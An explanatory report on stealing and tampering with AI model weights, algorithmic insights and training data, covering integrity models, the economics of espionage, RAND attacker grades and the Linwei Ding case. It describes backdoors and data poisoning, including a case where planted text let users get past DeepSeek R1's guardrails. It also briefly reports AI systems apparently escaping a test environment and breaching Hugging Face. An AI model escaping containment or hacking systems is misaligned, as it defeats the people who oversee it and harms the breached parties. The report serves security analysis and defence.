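# Stealing and altering AI algorithms, model weights and training data

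## What it means to steal data and what it means to alter it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have information that rivals, criminals and foreign governments want: the data their systems learn from, the methods and code used to train them, and the finished models. A cyberattacker who gets access to this information can copy it, which is theft, or secretly change it, which is alteration. Theft gets most of the attention, though officials have predicted since 2015 that alteration will grow. Both can start from the same break-in, but they damage different things.

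### Three properties of secure information

Security specialists judge the safety of information by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation. Availability means that authorised people can use it when they need to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the official US definitions in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), using wording from federal law. Its definition of integrity, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", is slightly wider than the everyday sense because it includes destruction.

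*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, gives an AI example for each property. Someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, breaks confidentiality. Someone who gives a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, breaks integrity. A denial-of-service attack that knocks out an AI data centre breaks availability. Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives already protect availability, because outages cost money immediately, and that integrity gets too little attention. They are arguing for the importance of their own subject, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives their view some support because it focuses on loss of confidentiality and discusses integrity only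 where the two overlap.

"Theft" is a slightly odd word for a breach of confidentiality, because the owner still has the data and loses only exclusive possession of it. Since nothing goes missing, such thefts are hard to notice and hard to measure. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders twice broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, in October 2026, and that they reached datasets and other AI-related data in the second breach. One customer, the software company Notion, heard of the incident on 2 November, but Fireworks did not tell Notion until 6 November that the attackers might have accessed its customers' data.

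Unlike a thief, an attacker who alters data may take nothing. The owner still has a file with the right name in the right place and wrongly continues to rely on it. According to the lecture notes for Purdue University's *Access Control* course, anyone can introduce bad information without reading anything, whereas leaking a secret requires reading it first.

Investigators therefore have to check each property separately, even after a single intrusion. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an attacker had compromised its internal datasets and service credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, as The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reported. (OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own AI systems, which had broken out of a testing environment,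 according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.) So confidentiality failed, but the integrity of the public files held as far as anyone could tell. The integrity of Hugging Face's servers also failed, because the attacker got in by uploading a malicious dataset that made them run the attacker's code.

### What there is to take or change

Training data and source code are two of the four kinds of information that matter most here. Training data is the text, computer code, images and other material that a model learns from. Source code is the written instructions that run the training and, later, the finished model.

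An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which developers use them. Some improve the main training run, such as a better network design or a better way of cleaning data at scale. Others improve a model after that run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further using people's judgements of its answers. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work. The definition excludes raw datasets, weights and anything already widely known in the field. Insights can range in size from a trick that may be explained in a few spoken sentences to a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

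Model weights are the end product of training. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists of many simple calculating units, or nodes. The weights are the numbers attached to the connections between them, as VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* explains. Before training, these numbers are useless. During training, the source code feeds the network a piece of training data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times on specialised chips. The insights determine how well training works, and computing power ("compute") determines how much of it the developer can do. RAND's earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) traces the weights to large investments in data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has the weights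 file and suitable machines can run the model.

This order of production shows the difference between theft and alteration more clearly than the definitions do. A thief who copies the training data still needs the code, the insights and the compute to make a model. But an attacker who changes the training data may also change the weights without touching them, because the developer will use the altered data in the next training run. Theft can also expose a little of what came earlier in production, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can reveal some of the insights that went into them.

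The effects of such an alteration are also hard to see. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote each instruction, and another programmer can read the code and find the instruction that does not belong. A model's behaviour comes from patterns in its data, so the effect of a harmful example is spread across the learned numbers. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the main reason AI integrity may be harder to defend than that of conventional programs.

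### Two classic accounts of integrity

The two standard accounts of integrity are both useful for AI, though neither was written with it in mind. The older is Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977), which came out of work for the US Air Force. Military computer security in the 1970s was about secrecy, or who may read what, and Biba turned to who may change what.

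Biba started from the dictionary definition of integrity, by which people have integrity if they stick to a code, whether or not the code is good. Likewise, a computer system has integrity if its users can trust it to adhere to a well-defined code of behaviour. Someone has to check at the outset that the system behaves properly, and integrity is then the assurance that nobody has corrupted it since.

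Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes that holds no secrets and is read by many harmless programs. Military logistics depends on it in a national emergency, so a malicious change could do more damage than any disclosure. A secrecy label alone cannot protect a file that everyone may read but no one may change. Biba therefore gave every program and file a second label, an integrity level. A file's level reflects the damage that tampering with it could cause, while a program's level reflects how far its user can be trusted and how much access the job requires.

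Write il(x) for the integrity level of x. Under the policy that Biba called strict integrity, the one that textbooks now call the Biba model, two rules govern a program s and a file o:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), so that no program takes in material less trustworthy than itself.
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), so that no program writes to anything more trustworthy than itself.

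(Another rule stops a program from calling a program at a higher level.) These rules reverse the military secrecy rules, under which a program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it.

To prove the guarantee, suppose that information travels from file o₁ to file oₙ₊₁ through a chain of programs, where program sᵢ reads file oᵢ and then writes to file oᵢ₊₁. The second rule gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ), and the first gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Hence il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ) at every step, and so il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). Information can therefore never reach a file that is more trusted than the one it came from. Biba acknowledged that this guarantee depends on the labels being correct, and he left aside programs that are faulty or malicious from the start.

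Strict integrity prevents programs from reading much of the data they might use. Biba described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but reading something less trustworthy than itself lowers the program's level to match. After program s reads object o, its new level is the smaller of il(s) and il(o). Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but the program itself must check what it reads.

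Ten years later the argument moved from military to commercial computing. David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, complained that most discussions of computer security were about controlling disclosure. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that data integrity is the primary concern for the part of data processing that runs a business and controls its assets, and they proposed an integrity policy drawn from existing commercial practice. Their paper prompted a workshop of specialists that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

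The underlying idea is that business records are a model of something real. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge text on the paper, gives the examples of a stock list and a set of ledgers. If a manager doubts these records, someone can count the stock in the warehouse or check the ledgers against the money.

Clark and Wilson's priority of preventing alteration over preventing disclosure applies only partly to AI. They were writing about the records a firm uses to control its assets, whereas an AI developer's weights are themselves the asset, and their value depends partly on nobody else having them. The warehouse check applies poorly, because a file of weights has no physical stock to compare it with. A developer can compare the file with an earlier copy, which will expose any change made after the copy, but if the training data was bad, the earlier copy is bad too.

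### Four hard cases

The line between theft and alteration looks clean until one tries it on actual attacks.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Many gangs now copy the files first and threaten to publish them as well. The copying is theft. The encryption is chiefly an attack on availability, which is lost when there is "disruption of access to or use of information", in the words of the American standard quoted by InterPARES Trust. A lawyer could also call the encryption a breach of integrity, because it changes the files without authorisation. But the victim learns of the attack from the ransom note and can no longer use the files, whereas alteration in the sense that matters for AI depends on the victim continuing to use what has been altered.

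The case of an employee who leaves for a competitor with an idea in memory is harder to classify, because no file moved and the employee had every right to learn the idea. But confidentiality protects information against disclosure to unauthorised people by any route, so the employee breaches it by telling the new employer about the idea or using it there. This is an ordinary way to lose algorithmic insights. Experts who took part in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Because general knowledge is excluded, an engineer who takes along a good understanding of machine learning has stolen nothing, but one who takes along an unpublished training method may have. In both cases the old employer's copy stays intact, so its integrity is not affected.

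If an intruder copies a dataset and then deletes the original, the copying is again theft. The deletion breaches availability, and also integrity under the American definition, which covers destruction. An owner who finds an empty folder knows that something has happened and can look for a backup. Partial deletion can be harder to notice. If an intruder removes only the examples that teach a model to recognise one kind of fraud, the dataset still looks genuine and every remaining entry is true, but the dataset as a whole is false. This deletion is a form of alteration, because one of the definitions in NIST's glossary describes integrity as protecting "the accuracy and completeness of assets", and the dataset is no longer complete.

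The last case is the hardest to fit to the definition. Someone puts harmful text on a public website, and a developer later collects the page as training data. This is a form of data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne report an instance from 2025, in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Pliny co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite, so the claim that the attack worked comes partly from the attacker.

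In the DeepSeek case, the attacker wrote text in places where anyone may write and never broke into the developer's systems. The developer fetched the text itself, and its own training run made the unauthorised change to the model. Biba's definition of integrity, which concerns whether a system still behaves as its makers intended, fits this case better than a definition that requires only that no intruder has edited the developer's files. Under that narrower definition, there would be no breach. Biba listed the "supplying of false data" among the threats from outside, and compared such indirect attacks to poison slipped into another person's food.

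His three policies also describe a developer's choices. Strict integrity would forbid a trusted model from learning from the open web. The low-water mark policy would allow it but rate the model no higher than the least trustworthy page it had learned from. A developer that collects web pages, filters them and still treats the resulting model as trustworthy is following something close to the ring policy. Its protection against planted text then depends on how good its filter is.

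## Why algorithms, model weights and training data are worth stealing

Stealing AI information is worthwhile if the information is expensive to make and cheap to copy, its advantage lasts long enough to matter, the thief can use it, and the thief could not have legally obtained something similar for less. If any of these conditions fails, the thief gains little for the risk. How well they hold depends on whether the thief takes model weights, algorithmic insights or training data, and the last condition is the most doubtful.

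### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Leading AI models are expensive, and the price of the final training run is a poor guide to what a developer spends on finding out what works, an expense that a thief can avoid. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took $5.6 million worth of computing, and noted that this figure left out earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware serves other projects too, so the difference between the two figures is not the research cost of one model.

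A thief who copies a model's weights gets that one model without paying for the research or the final training run. A thief who copies the training method still has to pay for a final run, but avoids the failed experiments. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes the same savings for countries that copy weapons. They spend less on research, avoid the inventor's mistakes and can put the money they save into improving the design. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantage of backwardness".

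Copying itself costs almost nothing once the thief has reached the files, and some insights do not even need a file.

Much training data comes from the public web, where a thief can collect it without breaking into anything. Data that people made specifically for training is more worth stealing, such as the problems and worked answers that a developer pays doctors, lawyers or programmers to write, and human raters' judgements of a model's replies. A thief who copies this data gets the results of that work without paying for it. Public text can also be worth stealing after a developer has cleaned it well, because the thief benefits from the cleaning method without having to learn how it works.

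### Which insights are worth taking

Insights vary so much that their value is hard to discuss in general. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them by six properties.

Size is the amount of information in the insight. One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode but not a whole training system. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work, each of whom is a possible source of a leak. Medium is the form the insight takes, such as a design document, source code, slides for executives or someone's memory. A training recipe may exist as code, documentation and its developers' knowledge, so a thief can target the least protected version. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. Rivals could easily notice the idea of a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible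 sign.

Transferability and shelf life affect an insight's value more than they affect its protection. A transferable insight works across many kinds of model, chip and task, while a niche technique may be useless outside the system it was designed for. An insight's shelf life ends when a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others might do so for years.

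Observability affects an insight's value to a thief as well as its security. If outsiders can work out the insight from the product, a thief has little reason to steal it. The best targets are insights that leave no trace in the product, work almost anywhere and would take others a long time to rediscover.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to guard. The transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, is compact and easy to pass on. They also imagine an adversary who obtained the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before their publication in 2017. The adversary would have gained no model, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable. Both examples show how valuable a theft might have been, but they are weaker evidence about actual thefts because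 the inventors published both ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify what the theft of any particular insight would be worth.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

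If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a developer whose methods are t months ahead needs less computing by a factor of

g^(t/12).

With g = 3 and t = 6, the factor is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. Suppose a company with six-month-old methods would have to spend $500 million on computing to train a model. If it steals the newer methods, it can train an equally good one for 500 ÷ 1.73, or about $289 million, saving $211 million on a single run. If it still spends the full $500 million, it gets a better model that would have cost $866 million with the old methods.

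The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The thief gets all the improvements of those six months, not just one trick.
- The methods work as well on the thief's chips and data as on the owner's.
- The thief has the staff to apply them, and would not have discovered any of them independently in the meantime.
- The cost of a run rises in proportion to the computing it uses.

Most of these overstate the thief's saving, so $211 million is closer to the maximum for one run than to the likely amount. But the thief can reuse the same methods on later runs and keep saving until the rest of the field catches up.

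The result also depends heavily on the yearly rate. With a twofold gain a year, the six-month factor is 1.41 and the thief's bill is $354 million. With a tenfold gain, the factor is 3.16 and the bill is $158 million. The trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite ends with models of 2023, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since. (Rounding matters much less. An exact halving every eight months gives a factor of 1.68 and a bill of $297 million.)

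Better algorithms also account for only part of the progress in leading models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train these models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this means that "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for how well the algorithms use it, grows about fifteenfold a year. A developer six months behind in both therefore trails by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. Stealing the leader's algorithms makes up a factor of about 1.73. The remaining factor of about 2.2 comes from a shortage of computing power, which the stolen algorithms don't provide.

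A lead of a few months, which would hardly matter in most industries, can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in AI because training runs are so expensive. It is worth that much only to a thief who is about to pay for such a run.

### Whether the thief can use it

Model weights are the easiest for a thief to use, because running or adapting the model takes suitable machines but no further research. A stolen insight has more lasting value because it can help the thief build better models, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that this depends on having enough computing power, data and engineers. A thief without them can still sell the insight to someone better equipped.

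Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. It includes laboratories, test facilities, skilled staff and an organisation's knowledge from earlier projects. Gilli and Gilli argue that a lack of it is a main reason espionage does so little to help countries copy advanced weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than Soviet ones.

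Copying weapons was once much easier. In 1905 the Japanese navy mostly sailed British-made warships. Japan bought foreign examples, studied them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Gilli and Gilli attribute the change to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Three loose screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

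Much of the skill needed to get such things right is tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully put into words. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Gilli and Gilli's two main cases are Imperial Germany, which quickly caught up with Britain's Dreadnought battleships, and China, which struggled to imitate the American F-22 fighter even though it used cyber espionage more extensively than any other country.

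The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. States also share weapons technology willingly, which may spread it better than hacking does. This is a fair point, but willing help has limits too. Gilli and Gilli mention Japan's F-2 fighter, which followed decades of collaboration with the United States. It was no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and it cost at least twice as much.

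AI fits this argument only in part. Military technologies are not "plug-and-play", as the Gillis put it in The Washington Post, but model weights very nearly are. A thief with a weights file has the finished product, and every copy works as well as the original, whereas a spy who steals the plans of a fighter still has to build it. Compact insights are also easy to use because engineers can write them down as rules and principles, as they could with the simple inventions of a century ago. The argument applies much better to a complete training system. Its code may suit only one company's chips and data, and the engineers may know from experience which settings fail without having recorded why, so a thief who copies the code does not get that knowledge. A thief may also lack enough chips to use the system, a problem similar to the one the Soviet propeller makers faced.

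The best measurement of the gains from espionage comes from East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the records of the Stasi, the East German secret police. One Stasi database, which by luck survived the upheaval after the fall of the Berlin Wall, lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each. Many of the informants were mid-ranking engineers and other employees of Western companies.

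Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to 16 sectors of industry. For each sector in West and East Germany, they calculated total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether the productivity gap between the two countries closed faster in sectors the Stasi had recently learned more about. They allowed for how far behind each sector started and for the research each country was doing openly.

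This comparison could mislead if the Stasi had sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. To guard against this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the test using only information from informants already active at the start of the period. They also used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. In the 2017 draft of the study, both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. The stolen information also did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed countries. This is consistent with the spying itself having helped East Germany.

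In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson conclude that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit. The benefit was largest in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The 2017 draft put the productivity gap at 189 percent in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. By that estimate, espionage lowered the productivity ratio by only 2 or 3 percent, far less than the later estimate of 13.3 percent. The result also depends on one sector, computers and electronics, where the Stasi collected the most information relative to output. When Glitz and Meyersson leave that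 sector out, the estimated effect on output per worker shrinks by about a third and can no longer be reliably distinguished from zero. Even with the sector included, the effect on output per worker is not statistically significant at the usual level in their more cautious test.

Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked from the Stasi's files, had already judged the programme a failure, partly for this reason and partly because secrecy clashed with the openness that good science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that the programme damaged research but consider it a success overall.

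The East German and Chinese evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because Glitz and Meyersson measured average gains across ordinary industry, while Gilli and Gilli looked at a few of the most complicated machines ever built. A country can gain something from thousands of stolen documents and still fail to copy a stealth fighter. Both studies also suggest that thieves already close to the leader gain the most. In AI, the most likely beneficiary of a stolen training method is therefore a rival developer with its own chips and researchers, or a state that can pass the method to one. Criminals without a training programme would gain more from stealing weights, or whatever they can sell.

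### What the thief could get without stealing

The strongest reason to doubt the value of theft is that good models are free. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of overall capability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5.

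An example shows how this works. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. GPT-5.5 appeared three days after Kimi and scored 158.2. (The margins of error on these scores are several points wide.)

If the average lag holds, someone who steals the best closed model on the day of its release has a lead of about four months before a free model matches it. This short lead reduces the value of stolen weights more than that of other stolen assets, because a weights file does not improve by itself, whereas the thief can also use a good training method in their next model.

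However, four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and reports that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies with the task. According to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. An intelligence service may well care more about those than about average performance. The overall lag shows no sign of disappearing, since Epoch put it at about three months in October 2025.

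A lag in months can also understate how far ahead the best model is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the closed model it matched. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A model that matches an older one will not satisfy someone who needs the best available, though the difference may not matter for many commercial purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the newest open models can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks (multi-step work done with little supervision) that lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

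Free alternatives also reduce the value of stolen methods. If published methods, like open models, are four months behind the secret ones, a developer that already uses everything published gains only four months by stealing. In the earlier example, the factor falls from 1.73 to 1.44, and the thief's cost rises from $289 million to $347 million. This is only an illustration, since Epoch measured models rather than methods, and a model's quality also depends on computing power and data.

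Stealing a model still has some advantages over downloading an open one. An intruder may be able to take a model before its release, which adds to its lead over open models. The companies that publish open models could also stop doing so. And open models may be so close behind partly because some of their developers train them on closed models' answers, a technique called distillation that is cheaper than breaking in. If closed developers learned to prevent this, open models might fall further behind, which would make stolen weights more valuable than they are now.

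Open models, however, raise the value of some insights and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques for improving a finished model are fairly cheap and simple to apply, so small teams or even individuals could use them on publicly available models. The same should be true of a modest set of expert-written examples. A group that could never afford to train a leading model can improve a free one with a stolen method or dataset, and the better the free model is, the less computing and expertise the group has to supply.

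## Theft by intruders, insiders and suppliers

Rival developers and states could gain the most from stealing AI secrets, and states can attempt thefts that nobody else could carry out. But many thefts need few resources. An employee with ordinary access can steal files that a foreign intelligence service might spend months trying to reach, and a careless supplier can leave the same files open to almost anyone.

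### Five grades of attacker

In its report on model weights, RAND (2024) graded attacks by the people, time and money behind them. It called the grades operational capacities and numbered them OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same grades in their later study of algorithmic insights.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
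| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies |
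| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Attackers can spend these budgets on "zero-days", which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a market price of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one, depending on the software. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, and the most expensive would cost more than twice what an OC3 group can spend.

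State operations can draw on more than the budgets suggest, because intelligence agencies have already paid for their tools, staff and listening posts. One more theft therefore costs an agency far less than it would cost a newcomer. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they save OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

OC3 includes both a group of ten professional hackers and a disgruntled researcher, who has less money and skill but is already inside the company. RAND groups them because defending against either takes about the same investment. The defences only partly overlap, so a company could keep out a criminal gang and still lose its secrets to a member of staff.

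The grades also assume that a foreign state is working in secret. A government willing to use its powers against a company in its own country would be much harder to stop.

### Nine kinds of attack

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of stealing insights and sort them into nine categories. Four of these cover most ordinary hacking. Attackers may run code of their choosing on a victim's computer, usually by exploiting a software flaw. They may use an employee's real password or digital key. They may defeat the system that controls access, for example by breaking its encryption. Or they may bypass that system because someone has misconfigured a database or left a second copy of the files in a less secure place. Such carelessness is common. More than 11 percent of reported US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself.

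Another category covers weaknesses specific to AI. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal a secret technique to an employee who is not authorized to see it. Attackers may also alter training data as a means of theft, poisoning it so that the finished model leaks information when its input contains a trigger.

"Human intelligence" is the espionage term for getting secrets through people. It includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and placing an agent among a company's job applicants. It also includes elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation so that the other person gives away more than they realise.

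Two categories involve getting physically close to the secrets. One is mainly surveillance and interception, such as watching a screen through a window, tapping a line or picking up the faint signals that equipment gives off. The other is physical access to the machines, which ranges from looking over someone's shoulder on a train to an armed break-in. Surveillance can go unnoticed for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans did not find until 1952.

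The last category is attacks through suppliers. A thief can start with the equipment and services a company relies on from other firms, the suppliers it shares information with, or the code written by strangers that makes up part of its products.

Attacks usually combine several methods. An intruder might exploit a flaw to get into one computer, find a password there and use it to open a document store.

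Most of the 44 methods apply to weights as well as insights, but the size of the weights affects which ones are practical. RAND assumed that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which gives the owner time to notice. A spy could photograph a diagram on a whiteboard, but could not collect a weights file with a camera or a hidden microphone. For this reason, five of the six methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added to the earlier list concern former employees, elicitation, or watching and listening. The sixth is the poisoning attack.

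### What 20 experts judged most dangerous

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their assessment largely on a panel of 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco over two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts judged which methods were feasible for each grade of attacker and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the answers about attacks with those about defences to find where the proposed defences were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

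The panel worried most about human intelligence gathering. Technical defences can stop a file from leaving a network, but they can do little to stop a researcher from explaining an idea at a conference dinner. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Former employees may also not recognise that something they know belongs to their old company. RAND's earlier study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, also found broad agreement that insiders were a serious risk. This lends the panel's view some support, though the two studies shared two authors and much of their method.

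The panel judged several weaknesses to be open even to amateurs at OC1:

- passwords and keys left where others can find them
- systems that someone has set up wrongly
- staff who fall for a deceptive message or call
- former employees
- compromised software from outside suppliers

These attacks need little skill because they depend on the victim's mistakes. Attackers can also go through software suppliers, because AI developers rely heavily on open-source code that outsiders can contribute to. Tampering with hardware on its way to a customer is much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack access to factories or shipments.

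Under RAND's definitions, which the later study adapted, the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the thief towards the goal, even if several harder steps remain. The panel's amateur list therefore means only that an amateur might well get a first foothold in a poorly defended company. Stealing the best-kept secrets of a leading AI developer would be much harder.

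On the other hand, each rating concerns a single operation, and companies face many. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of success and attackers try it 50 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. (This treats the attempts as independent. In practice, a defence that stops one attempt will often stop the next in the same way.)

The ratings run from 1, for low feasibility, to 5, for high feasibility, but their meaning is not entirely clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them in one chapter as scores from 1 to 5, and in another as yes-or-no answers that the researchers combined and converted to five points. If the second description is right, a high score shows that most experts thought an attack feasible, but not how easy they thought it was. An attack could get the top score even if all 20 experts considered it barely possible.

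The panel was also not a representative sample. It had four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one each in AI research and supply-chain attacks. Background affected some of the answers. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielding against stray signals were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states. If all 20 members answered a question, one person changing their answer would move the result by five percentage points.

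A panel like this is good at finding weaknesses that a single security team would miss, and its broad conclusions deserve some weight where people from different backgrounds agree, but it cannot measure how often each kind of theft happens. Small differences between scores mean little, especially for attacks by states, since the experts in RAND's earlier study disagreed much more about these than about attacks by amateurs and criminals.

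### An insider at Google

An insider committed the most fully documented publicly known theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential designs for the data centres where the company trains and runs large AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he copied files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

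The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They were closer to computer engineering than to training methods, and they were not model weights. They would attract a thief because someone who steals training methods still needs computing power. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia.

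Accounts differ on the size of the theft because they count different things. The Justice Department cites more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's wider count of more than 1,000 files and roughly 14,000 pages, including 105 documents that formed the core of the case.

While he was still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google identification card to make it look as if he was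 at the office.

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that China's government would benefit.

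On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The usual range for the offence was zero to six months, but the judge thought this understated its seriousness, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

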